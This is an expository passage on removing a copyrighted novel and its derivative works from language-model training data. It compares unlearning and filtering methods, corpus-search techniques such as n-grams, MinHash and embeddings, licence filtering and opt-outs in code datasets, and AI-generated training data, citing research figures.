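
| Forget set | Word-for-word recall | Answers about the books | Privacy leakage (goal: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5 |
| Original text | 0.0 | 1.2 | −42.1 |
| 30% of words hidden | 0.1 | 0.3 | −49.4 |
| Paraphrase | 0.1 | 0.0 | −53.4 |

The paraphrase stopped the recitation as well as the original text did. On privacy leakage, the last column shows that the original text closed only about a quarter of the gap to the retrained reference, and the paraphrase closed 7%. An attacker could still detect that the books had been in the training data. Wang and colleagues describe this effect as strong suppression, but the figures don't support that description.

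Leaving items off the list has a different effect in unlearning than in data removal. In *Confess What You Know* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 invented authors, then used gradient ascent to unlearn only five of the ten. After 60 steps, the average probability of the listed facts had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312. The probability of the five unlisted facts about the same authors fell to 0.624, and that of facts about unrelated authors fell to 0.658. The unlisted facts became less likely only because the whole model got worse.

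The researchers explain this with an approximation. One step of gradient ascent on F changes the loss on another set of texts, T, by about

η ⟨g_F, g_T⟩

where g_F and g_T are the gradients for the two sets and the brackets denote their inner product, which is large when they point the same way. Gradients for different facts about one author turned out to have little in common, so suppressing one fact had almost no specific effect on the next.

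An unlearning request can also be too broad. When the researchers added five facts per author that the model had never learned, the probability of facts about unrelated authors fell to 0.412 instead of 0.658. There was nothing to erase for the added facts, and their gradients overlapped with those of almost everything else. A cautious developer that adds every doubtful item to F could therefore damage the model, whereas removing the same items in a scrub would only reduce the training data.

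The two experiments suggest that suppression might also affect some unlisted derivatives. Suppressing a paraphrase of *Harry Potter* also suppressed the original, so gradient ascent on the English text of *Nine Winters Ashore* might make the model less likely to generate the retyped chapter, and perhaps the translation. Exact unlearning would leave both untouched unless they were in F. But anything that appears only in an unlisted item, such as a scene the scriptwriter added, would probably survive suppression. Neither experiment tested translations or adaptations.

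### Filtering and unlearning under later fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model, which anyone who downloads its weights can do, is another way to check whether knowledge is gone or merely hidden. The most direct comparisons of filtering with unlearning come from work on dangerous knowledge, which removes whole topics rather than single works.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. Before training some of the models, they removed documents related to biological weapons from the data. Their strictest filter deleted any document with two or more terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, and still took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. They found no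 loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

They then tried to teach the models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than unfiltered models later treated with circuit breaking, which scrambles internal signals much as RMU does. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' knowledge of the topic.

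The Wikipedia result is more relevant to copyright because fine-tuning a model on unrelated text should not bring the novel back. No removal method can prevent a user from supplying the novel by fine-tuning on it.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still easily use a passage containing the answer when it was in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but none of the defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

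Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression during the original training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous topic. After removing the most medical documents, which made up 20% of their corpus by tokens, they trained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to make each model as good at predicting such papers as an unfiltered one. For their largest models, with about a billion parameters, the results were:

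| Method | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering whole documents, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering plus suppression during training (DETER) | 2.09 million |

RMU after training added little to filtering, while suppression during training meant that relearning took about 20 times as much training. But 0.10 million tokens is only about the length of a novel, so plain filtering looks much weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*. The difference may come mainly from the tests. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions in *Deep Ignorance*, whereas DETER measured how well models predicted medical papers, which can improve just from picking up their vocabulary and style. The DETER models were also much smaller.

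DETER would be a poor choice for a developer that wants a clean room. It returns the removed documents to training, though only as examples of what not to write, so a model treated this way for *Nine Winters Ashore* would have had access to the novel. By design, it would also do worse on the novel than a retrained model that had never seen it.

It's also uncertain how far either result applies to a single book. If a topic filter misses one paper on viruses, the model gains a small part of a large subject. If a scrub misses one scan of the novel, the model gets the whole book. A developer choosing a method for the novel would face roughly these trade-offs:

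| Method | Cost | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrubbing and retraining | A search for derivative works and a full training run | No access to the work, if the search found everything | A missed copy or derivative stays in the data |
| SISA | Retraining every affected shard, and running many models | Exact match with SISA training on D \ F | Derivatives missing from F remain, and a widely copied work affects every shard |
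| Gradient ascent | A short fine-tuning run | None | Unlisted facts remain, and unrelated knowledge suffers |
| NPO | A short fine-tuning run | None | Recitation stops, but traces of the work remain detectable |
| DETER | A full training run with about 2% more steps | None, though relearning takes longer in tests | The model trains on the work it is meant to avoid |

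## How well can derivative works be found by searching the corpus?

A developer that wants to scrub *Nine Winters Ashore* has the text of the novel and a corpus of perhaps a billion documents. The fastest search methods look for matching words, so they find copies and quotations reliably but miss the Spanish translation and most retellings. Methods that compare meaning can find some of these, but they also flag many documents that took nothing from the novel, which someone has to sort out.

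### Matching exact words

Comparing every passage of the novel with every position in the corpus would take far too long, so search programs first build an index. One common kind is the suffix array, which Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used to find repeated text in training data. The program joins all the documents into one long string and takes every suffix of it, meaning the text from a given position to the end. It sorts the suffixes alphabetically and records where each one starts. For the string "banana", the result is:

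| Sorted suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column (6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3). Suffixes that begin with "ana" are next to each other, so the program can find every occurrence of "ana" by repeatedly halving the list, as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. In a corpus of a trillion tokens, this takes about 40 steps. Repeated passages are also next to each other, so a single pass through the list finds all of them.

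Lee and colleagues applied this to C4, a 350-gigabyte collection of English web pages. Building the array took less than 12 hours on one large machine, a negligible amount of computation compared with training a model. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 40 words. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens are very common in ordinary English, but the researchers checked matches of 25 tokens by hand and found no false positives. They doubled that length to be safe. Matching passages made up about 7% of C4.

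Searching for runs of 50 tokens that match the novel would find a review that quotes three paragraphs of it. The search could miss a retyped chapter, because one typing error every 20 words would leave no matching run that long.

Shorter n-grams can find copies with more errors. The developer lists every overlapping run of, say, 13 words in the novel and flags any document that contains one of them. OpenAI used 13-grams to check GPT-3's training data for test questions. In the retyped chapter, each 19-word stretch between errors contains seven 13-grams, and one is enough to flag the document. If the typist made an error every 10 words, no 13-gram would be intact. The developer could then use even shorter n-grams, but these would also match some stock phrases.

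Olsen, Lison and colleagues (2026), in *FindMyText*, get around this by also using the positions of the matches:

1. The program converts each short n-gram into a number, called a hash, and keeps only the smallest hash in each stretch of text. This saves space, and any long enough shared passage still produces at least one match.
2. For every match between the novel and a document, it subtracts the position in the novel from the position in the document.
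3. It looks for chains of nearby matches for which this difference stays almost constant, as it does throughout a copied passage. Chance matches are scattered.

Researchers tested the method on 171 million web pages. The queries were half-page excerpts with altered capitalization, split words and stray page numbers, each surrounded by unrelated text. The program scored 0.999 at distinguishing these from 1,000 decoys, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. Indexing the pages took less than two hours on a computing cluster.

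The decoys limit what this result means for scrubbing. Olsen and colleagues made them by shuffling the passages of documents from the corpus and having a language model paraphrase them until no more than a sentence or two still matched. The program got its score by ignoring these decoys. Under Cohen's definition, many of them would count as derived from the original documents, so a scrub would have to delete them. The researchers warn that the tool is not meant to find derivative works that are extensively rewritten, paraphrased or translated.

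### Comparing whole documents

Developers often remove near-duplicates from a corpus with MinHash, which estimates how much two whole documents overlap. The measure behind it is the Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of n-grams in two documents, it is the number they share divided by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Calculating this for every pair in a billion documents is impossible. MinHash instead applies a hash function to all the n-grams in a document and keeps the smallest value. The chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their Jaccard similarity, so repeating this with many hash functions gives an estimate. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 functions in 450 groups of 20. Two documents became a candidate pair if all 20 values agreed in at least one group, which for a Jaccard similarity of s happens with probability

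1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

| Jaccard similarity (s) | Chance of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Almost 100% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% |
| 0.7 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% |

The program then compared each candidate pair directly. It kept a pair if the Jaccard similarity was above 0.8 and one document could be turned into the other with few insertions, deletions and substitutions.

MinHash works well for the fan site's scan of the novel. If the novel has 100,000 words and the scan has 300 errors, the Jaccard similarity between their sets of 5-grams is at least 0.97, because each error changes at most five 5-grams.

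A quotation is different. Suppose a 2,000-word review quotes 200 words of the novel:

- The quotation contains 196 5-grams, which are the ones the two documents share.
- The novel contains 99,996 and the review 1,996, so together they have 99,996 + 1,996 − 196 = 101,796 different 5-grams, if none repeat.
- The Jaccard similarity is 196 / 101,796, or about 0.002.

The chance that MinHash pairs the two documents is less than one in 10⁵⁰. A 13-gram search finds the review easily, because a single match is enough and the quotation contains 188. MinHash is also unlikely to match the retyped chapter to the novel, because even with no typing mistakes, a 4,000-word chapter would have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.04 with the whole book. The developer could split the novel into pages and search for each one, but would have to split every document in the corpus similarly.

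### Allowing similar words

A person who wants to disguise a copy can replace words with synonyms. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, built a search program that allows for this. It represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words people use in similar ways. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. For "gold" and "bronze" it is 0.63, and for "medal" and "medals" it is 0.85. If cᵢ is the cosine similarity of the i-th pair of words in two phrases, the similarity of the phrases is

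1 − log_β(Σ(β^(1−cᵢ) − 1) + 1), with β = 10,000

This gives 0.62 for "gold medal" and "bronze medals". The result is always close to the similarity of the worst-matching pair, and each further imperfect match lowers it slightly. The program also allows extra or missing words, with a smaller penalty for words like "the" than for rarer ones.

If every word had 20 near-synonyms, a ten-word phrase would have about 10 trillion variants. The program avoids checking most of them by building phrases from left to right. For the query "olympics gold medal", it lists words similar to "olympics" and uses a suffix array to discard any that don't occur in the corpus. It then adds words similar to "gold" after each remaining word, discards the two-word phrases that don't occur, and does the same for "medal". Most combinations of words never occur in real text, so few are left at each step.

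In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the median search took 0.09 seconds, and 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. At the median speed, a developer could search for all of the novel's roughly 100,000 overlapping ten-word phrases in about two and a half hours. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes.

The soft search found few matches that exact matching missed when Yoneda and colleagues searched the corpus for 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. Exact matching flagged 338 questions. The soft search flagged another 36, of which the researchers confirmed 29 as real matches. Eighteen of those had minor changes such as an added comma, and eleven were the same question with different numbers.

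SoftMatcha 2 compares words one at a time, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It also uses separate indexes and word vectors for each language, so a search for an English novel won't find its Spanish translation.

### Searching by meaning

An embedding represents a whole passage as a list of numbers, as a word vector does for a word. A neural network computes these lists, and passages with similar content get similar lists even if they have few words in common. The developer embeds every passage in the corpus and looks for the ones closest to passages from the novel.

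Olsen and colleagues included embedding search in their test on Wikipedia articles, where it scored 0.000. The test rewarded ranking edited excerpts above paraphrased decoys, but embedding search ranked practically all the decoys above all the excerpts. A scrub has to find both paraphrases and edited excerpts, so the developer would need embeddings as well as a word-matching method.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tried embedding search on a real training corpus. They were looking for benchmark questions rather than copyrighted works. The corpus belonged to Olmo 3, a language model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data. For each question they searched for "semantic duplicates", meaning training items from which a model could learn everything it needed to answer the question.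 They worked in four steps:

1. They took a random 1% of the pretraining data, the general text used in the first and longest phase of training, and all the data from the later phases. Embedding these 260 gigabytes took about two days on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia processor.
2. They calculated the cosine similarity between each question and every passage, and kept the closest 0.1%.
3. From these they picked 100 passages per question in each of five training datasets, either the closest or a random sample. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each was a semantic duplicate.
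4. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the pairs that the first had accepted.

Every question in MBPP, a set of beginner's Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the questions from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Checking only the closest passage to each CodeForces question would have found a duplicate for just 28.4% of them. Between 60% and 85% of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates, so a high score did not prove duplication.

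The judge also made mistakes when Spiesberger and colleagues checked it against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It accepted at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same task. When the training item was a harder problem whose solution also covered the question, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates.

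The researchers then applied the filters that AI companies use to keep test questions out of their training data, along with some standard alternatives, to the duplicates they had confirmed. These are the shares that each would have removed:

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Matching 50-character strings (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's own filters | 5.83% | 0.10% |
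| Claude Opus 4.5's filters | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash plus 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single method removed more than about 6.5%. The filters may do better on raw text, because Olmo's developers had already filtered this data and had probably removed some of the easier matches. Companies use these same methods. Spiesberger and colleagues looked at the published filtering procedures for nine models, and every method the companies named matches strings. Google mentions a semantic filter for Gemini 2.5 but doesn't describe it.

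Even exact copies can stay in the training data if nobody runs the right search. One of Olmo's later training sets contained at least 49.5% of the puzzles in another benchmark, ZebraLogic, word for word. Olmo's developers have since fixed this.

### Why test questions are an imperfect stand-in

The 6.5% figure doesn't show how many derivative works a filter would miss, because a semantic duplicate shares a task with a test question but may share none of its protected expression. When the researchers sorted a sample of the duplicates by type, 63.2% of those for CodeForces and 42.9% of those for MBPP had only an algorithm in common with the question. Copyright doesn't cover algorithms, so these items should stay in the corpus, like the unrelated selkie novel.

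Restatements, paraphrases and translations into another human or programming language are closer to what a scrub has to find. They made up 27% of the CodeForces duplicates and 30% of the MBPP ones. But they are still a poor comparison for works derived from a novel, because a short question such as MBPP's "Write a function to find the volume of a sphere" can be reworded in only a limited number of ways.

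The reason the filters failed does apply to derivative works, though, because a program that looks for matching strings can't find a retelling that has none. The embedding search did find duplicates in other human languages, although they were only 1% to 2% of the total.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether the missed duplicates affected a model. They used a benchmark of short murder mysteries, each generated from a logical outline, and had a language model write new stories from the same outlines. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on the new stories raised its accuracy on the original mysteries from 66% to about 86%, almost as much as fine-tuning it on the originals. But accuracy rose just as much on mysteries the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning, so the model had mainly learned how to solve this kind of puzzle. The result is therefore weak evidence that a missed retelling does nearly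 as much damage as a missed copy.

The MBPP results separate the two effects better. Exact copies raised accuracy by 16.6 percentage points on the copied questions and 2.4 points on the rest. Rewritten solutions raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points. The rewritten solutions seem to have taught the model mostly a general skill, which copyright doesn't protect, and little about the particular questions. A detailed study guide to a novel might pass on more protected material, since copyright covers the novel's characters and plot.

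### What each method would find

Judging by how the methods work, a developer could expect roughly these results for *Nine Winters Ashore*:

| Item | 50-token match | 13-gram match | Whole-document MinHash | Soft match | Embeddings and judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirated copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retyped chapter, an error every 20 words | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Review with quotations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Likely |
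| Film script | In long speeches | Yes | No | Yes | Likely |
| Parody of the opening chapter | Unlikely | Perhaps | No | Perhaps | Likely |
| Spanish translation | No | No | No | No | Likely |
| Study guide | No | Unlikely | No | Unlikely | Likely |
| Plot summary | No | Unlikely | No | Unlikely | Likely |
| Fan fiction | No | No | No | No | Perhaps |

The translation and the script are easier to find than the table suggests. The novelist licensed both, so she or her publisher can give the developer the texts to search for. An exact search for the Spanish text would find every copy of the licensed translation, but not a translation that a fan had made independently.

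Embedding a full pretraining corpus is practical for a large company. The full pretraining data for Olmo 3 is about a hundred times the size of the sample, so embedding all of it would take the same eight processors more than six months. A large company could spread the work over a few thousand processors and finish within a day, and could then reuse the embeddings for every other book it had to remove.

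### A million false alarms

The harder problem is that derivative works are rare. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 10,000 that stem from the novel. The developer has an excellent detector, which finds 90% of the derivatives and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other documents:

- It correctly flags 9,000 derivatives.
- It wrongly flags 0.1% of 999,990,000 documents, or about a million.
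- It misses 1,000 derivatives.

Fewer than 1% of the flagged documents derive from the novel. At one minute per document, a reviewer would need about 17,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work, to check them all.

Real detectors may be worse. Spiesberger and colleagues used their judge's labels to train smaller, cheaper classifiers. Their CodeForces classifier found 83.6% of the duplicates in a test set and wrongly flagged three of the 384 other pairs. About 97% of its flags were correct, but only because a quarter of the test pairs were duplicates. With the same error rates in the billion-document corpus, it would wrongly flag almost eight million documents, and about one flag in 900 would be correct.

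For one novel, the developer could skip the review and delete everything the detector flagged, since a million documents is only 0.1% of the corpus. But if a thousand novelists made the same request and the errors were randomly distributed, the developer would delete about 63% of the corpus. In practice the errors would probably overlap, because a detector looking for novels will mostly confuse them with other fiction. The developer would then lose a large share of the corpus's fiction and criticism but little else.

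Reviewing or deleting the flagged documents leaves the 1,000 derivatives that the detector missed in the corpus, far more than the handful that the differential-privacy guarantee can cover. A looser threshold would find some of them but also raise more false alarms. The developer also wouldn't know how many derivatives the detector had missed. It could plant some known derivatives in the corpus and count how many the detector found, but this would measure only how well it finds the kinds of derivative that someone had thought to plant.

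### Can a language model do the judging?

A language model could at least do the first round of reading. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (Scharrenberg and Sun, 2026) describes PSALM, a system that compares two texts using ideas from EU copyright law. Six of its ten parts score similarity in writing style, narrative voice, character, plot, scenes and invented world. The other four cover parody, pastiche, quotation and stock scenes. Each part consists of smaller questions that a language model answers on a five-level scale.

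Scharrenberg and Sun tested each part on five pairs of texts they had assembled to represent different levels of similarity, and ran every comparison five times. At least 92% of each part's scores were within 0.1 of the intended value on a scale from 0 to 1. The parts for character and pastiche had the largest errors, which matters for the fan fiction about Ishbel.

The researchers supplied the intended values themselves, and they accept that legal experts still need to check how the scores relate to infringement. A developer would also have to change PSALM before using it for a scrub, because a high score for style alone doesn't justify deleting a later author's book, and a scrub removes parodies whether or not they are lawful.

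Researchers have built similar judges for pictures. In *CopyJudge* (2025), several models that process both images and text debate whether a generated picture is too similar to a copyrighted one. They compare one pair at a time, so a developer would still need a way to pick out candidates from the corpus. This could be difficult for the holiday photographs from Disney World, because a photograph with Mickey Mouse in one corner probably looks, as a whole, more like other holiday photographs than like an official drawing, much as the quotation gets lost in the review. A short musical sample in a long recording would probably be hard to find for the same reason.

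### Why no threshold settles it

Olsen and colleagues say that matching copied passages is closely aligned with substantial similarity. That may hold for a review that quotes the novel, but the KinderGuides were retellings for children, and their publishers still lost in court.

*Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) describes abstraction-filtration-comparison, a test that courts first used for software. The court breaks the work into its components, filters out ideas, facts and functional elements, and compares what is left. *CopyJudge* has its models follow the same steps. The filtering is hard to automate because it depends on which elements the author invented and which were already available.

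Suppose *Nine Winters Ashore* quotes 200 words of the nineteenth-century folk tale, and a website about folklore quotes the same 200 words. An exact search would find a perfect match on the website, even though the website took nothing from the novelist. The fan fiction probably takes protected expression, but it may share no phrase with the novel except Ishbel's name. Any threshold low enough to catch the fan fiction would also catch the website. Embeddings would produce different mistakes. For example, the unrelated selkie novel could easily score higher than a story about Ishbel set twenty years later in another town.

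Cohen suggests that a precise definition of substantial similarity may be impossible. One interpretation Cohen offers is the opinion of a typical judge or jury, but no developer can put a million flagged documents before a jury. A developer can instead use thresholds to choose which documents a person reads. Someone who knows both the novel and the law can then decide about the plot summary and the fan fiction, though a court could still disagree.

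## Can licences, opt-outs and provenance records replace the search?

A developer could start with an empty corpus and admit only documents it has permission to use, instead of searching a billion documents for traces of *Nine Winters Ashore*. This would keep out most pirated copies and leave much less to search. The developer would still have to search what it admitted, because a document with a valid licence can still quote three paragraphs of the novel.

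### Permission and content

Vyas and colleagues suggested that a dataset is safe if everything in it is licensed or free of copyright, but Cohen objects that a licensed derivative can still carry the original's expression into a model.

The two standards give different results on the twelve-item corpus. Suppose the developer accepts only public-domain works and works under an open licence, which lets anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. This rule excludes the pirated copy, the translation and the film script. It admits the parody, the review with quotations and the plot summary if their writers chose an open licence, as Wikipedia's contributors do, but those writers could license only what they had added, not the novelist's sentences. A scrub would delete the parody and the review, and perhaps the summary. It would keep the unrelated selkie novel, which the licence rule excludes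 because its author never released it under an open licence.

Paying for licences doesn't solve the problem either. A developer might buy the right to train on a Spanish publisher's whole catalogue, including the translation, but the novelist may have allowed the publisher only to print and sell the book. Even if she also agreed to training on the translation, she may not have agreed to a chatbot reciting her novel in English.

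A document's date can guarantee that it is clean, because nothing written before the novel can derive from it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text that includes many books published before 1929. These books cannot contain anything from a modern novel unless a recent edition has added an introduction or notes. But a model trained only on such books would have no information about the past century.

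### Filtering code by licence

Source code is the best-measured case because programmers use version control, software that records every change to a file and when it happened. In *The Stack*, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a large collection of code for training language models. They downloaded 137 million repositories, each containing a project's files and their history, from the code-sharing site GitHub.

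The owners of 26 million repositories had set a licence on the site. For the rest, the researchers used a program that looks for licence texts among the files. They detected no licence in more than 80% of all the repositories. They kept code under permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which impose few conditions, and left out code under "copyleft" licences such as the GPL, which require people who share modified versions to use the same terms. This left 3.1 terabytes, about a tenth of the data and a fifth of the files they had collected in 30 programming languages.

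The same file often appears in several repositories with different licences. Kocetkov and colleagues kept a file if at least one of its repositories had a permissive licence. This keeps permissive code that someone has copied into a GPL project, but if 99 repositories hold a file under the GPL and one programmer pastes it into an MIT project, that file also counts as permissive. The researchers acknowledge this risk and ask users to report such files.

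A project usually keeps its licence in a separate file in its top folder, so a programmer who copies one file can easily leave the licence behind. A detector then finds only the new project's licence. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who redistributes the code to keep the licence text and notices, so the omission can breach even a permissive licence.

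Websites can also attach a new licence. According to *Sourcerer's Apprentice and the study of code snippet migration* (2018), anyone who posted code on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow placed it under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA 3.0. Someone who posts another person's code may have no right to license it, but a developer who collects the page will see only the site's licence.

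### Tracing copied files to their origins

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) measured how often the recorded origin of code is wrong in The Stack v2, the dataset introduced in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024). The dataset also includes code with no detectable licence, although whoever wrote such code keeps all rights by default.

They compared it with World of Code, a research archive that covers nearly all public version-controlled projects and holds more than 26 billion versions of files. For each file in The Stack v2:

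1. They used a hash of its contents to find every project in the archive with an identical file.
2. They took the project with the earliest recorded copy as the origin.
3. They compared this with the repository listed in The Stack v2 and, if the two differed, compared the licences.

Of the 583 million different files in The Stack v2, 90 million had appeared in more than one project. For 61 million of those, or 67%, the dataset listed a project other than the origin. The licences also differed for 22 million files. The table gives the counts for the full dataset and for a smaller version from which the makers had removed near-duplicates and low-quality code:

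| Licence recorded in The Stack v2 | Licence of the original project | Full dataset | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | None found | 10,257,891 | 721,920 |
| None found | Permissive | 9,309,959 | 658,085 |
| None found | Restrictive | 1,868,500 | 193,358 |
| Permissive | Restrictive | 1,024,095 | 92,633 |

A developer who trusted the recorded licences would wrongly accept the files in the first and last rows. The full dataset contains 11.3 million such files, about 2% of the total, even though its makers set out to filter by licence.

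The true number could be higher or lower. The method misses every edited copy, because changing a single character changes a file's hash, and it can't trace code that first appeared outside public version control. But some mismatches may be innocent, since a programmer can publish their own file in two projects under different licences. Jahanshahi and Mockus also assumed that each project's licence applied to all of its files, which isn't always true.

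A correct licence isn't enough for a scrub. Another 38 million files had the wrong origin but the same kind of licence in both places. A licence check wouldn't flag these copies, but a programmer who wanted their work out of the dataset would want them removed too.

### Opting out

The Stack lets programmers ask for their code to be removed. They fill in a form with their GitHub username, then post a request from that account to prove it's theirs. According to Kocetkov and colleagues, the maintainers then mark every public repository under that username for removal from the next release and keep a record so that the code doesn't return later. People who download the dataset must agree to use the latest permitted version. Removing the code from the dataset doesn't change models that developers have already trained.

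Opting out a repository does not remove copies of its code from other people's repositories. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes a model trained on part of The Stack, lists this as a limitation, because open licences allow anyone to copy the code and the copies are hard to remove.

Such copying is very common. Kocetkov and colleagues found 51.76 billion files in the repositories they downloaded, but only 5.28 billion different ones, so the average file appeared about ten times. By Jahanshahi and Mockus's figures, about one file in ten in The Stack v2 is listed under a repository other than its origin. An opt-out by username could miss these files, because a request that covers only the original author's repositories won't reach a copy listed under someone else's.

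The maintainers could also delete every file whose hash matches one in the programmer's repositories. This would take little compute and catch exact copies anywhere in the dataset. Finding edited copies would still require the text-matching methods from the previous section.

Opt-outs for websites have the same weakness. A site's owner can ask AI companies to keep their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, off the site. Kandpal and colleagues note a sharp increase in such blocks in mid-2023. The novelist can block crawlers from her own site, but not from the forum where readers typed out her chapters or the fan site with the scan, and she may not know that either exists.

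### Openly licensed text

Prose has no equivalent of World of Code. A forum post has a date and a username, but usually no record of where its author got the words. People who build openly licensed text corpora therefore have to decide which sources to trust.

The Common Pile, with eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, is one of the stricter attempts. Kandpal and colleagues use the term "license laundering" for redistributing a copyrighted work under an incorrect licence, usually without owning the rights. To avoid this, they used only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They left out OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work, and YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts. They transcribed videos from more than 2,000 YouTube channels, which they chose by hand because they released original material.

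Ordinary web pages from 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, were searched for Creative Commons markers. Many of the matches were false, such as a page that credited one openly licensed photograph above an article with no licence. The 1,000 largest sites were checked by hand, and only those that put all their content under a Creative Commons licence were kept.

They also warn against relying on a collection's licence. The large web corpora Dolma and FineWeb use the ODC-By licence, which covers the collection but not the documents in it, so a developer could easily mistake either one for openly licensed text.

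Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that the Common Pile may include some works reposted under a licence the rights holder never gave, and that a public-domain government report can quote a book still in copyright. For code, they relied on the licence detection in The Stack v2, so they may have inherited some of its mistakes.

Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, accept more risk. Their corpus of 211 billion tokens includes government websites without an explicit licence, because they argue that using these sites is probably fair use. It also includes transcripts from YouTube Commons, which Kandpal and colleagues had rejected. Nguyen, May and colleagues found more web pages by searching for phrases such as "CC-BY-SA" and excluding pages with phrases such as "all rights reserved". A similar search gave Kandpal and colleagues many false matches.

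They also approved about 50 websites by hand, after two of them checked each site's terms. One is fandom.com, where fans write encyclopedias about novels, films and games. A page there could retell Ishbel's story from the ledger to the harbour and quote her best lines. The fan who wrote the page can license their own sentences, but not the lines they quote from the novel.

Nguyen and colleagues write that they "do not and cannot guarantee" an absence of legal risk, and advise users to consult a lawyer. They think that training on a Wikipedia article about Spiderman, for example, is probably low-risk, but that the model might then write new stories about a character called Spiderman. They treat this as a trademark problem and leave it for future work. It could also be a copyright problem, given how the court treated characters in the KinderGuides case.

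Strict sourcing makes models perform worse, though perhaps by less than many developers assumed. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on the Common Pile and found them competitive with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which date from 2023. The Common Pile models did worse on some tests of everyday common sense, possibly because the corpus has few personal blogs and hobby sites. Qwen3 8B, trained on at least 18 times as much text, was better overall.

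### Training data written by other models

Text and images from AI models can bring a work back into a corpus without leaving any record of it. Suppose a developer asks a language model to write reading exercises based on the nineteenth-century selkie tale. If that model was trained on the novel, it might write about a cannery bookkeeper who finds a sealskin through an insurance payment. The developer records the source as a public-domain folk tale. That is accurate for the starting text, but the record doesn't show that the bookkeeper came from the novel, through the model's weights.

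Kandpal and colleagues avoid AI-generated text, partly because no one has established whether people can put whatever licence they like on the output of a model trained on unlicensed data. This keeps out datasets known to be synthetic, but probably not every web page that someone wrote with a chatbot and posted under their own name.

Nguyen and colleagues use a great deal of AI-generated text. When they left out the instruction, reasoning and mathematics data, much of which came from models, their test model's score on school-level mathematics problems fell from 47% to 3%. They require the starting material to be permissively licensed or in the public domain, and the model that generates the text to have a permissive licence. But a licence on a model's weights only gives people permission to use them, and the developer may still have trained the model on anything, including the pirated copy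 of the novel.

The corpus also contains web pages that a model has rephrased, taken from two earlier collections, Nemotron-CC and MagaCorpus. If a model rephrases the forum post with the retyped chapter, a search for matching words may miss it, even though the characters and events remain. The rephrasing could also drop an "all rights reserved" notice, so a keyword filter run afterwards would miss the page too.

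### The case of Adobe Firefly

The best-documented example of AI output in a supposedly clean dataset is the training data for Firefly, the image generator Adobe released in 2023. Adobe called Firefly "commercially safe" because it had trained the model mainly on Adobe Stock, its library of licensed pictures. It contrasted this with rivals such as Midjourney, which had collected images from across the web. In April 2024, Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* revealed that some of Firefly's training images had been generated by those rivals' models.

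People who sold pictures through Adobe Stock had been submitting images made with Midjourney and other generators. Shibu explains in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* that they had to label the images as AI-generated but didn't have to name the generator. About 57 million images in the library, or 14% of the total, had the label. Adobe said about 5% of the images in Firefly's training data were AI-generated.

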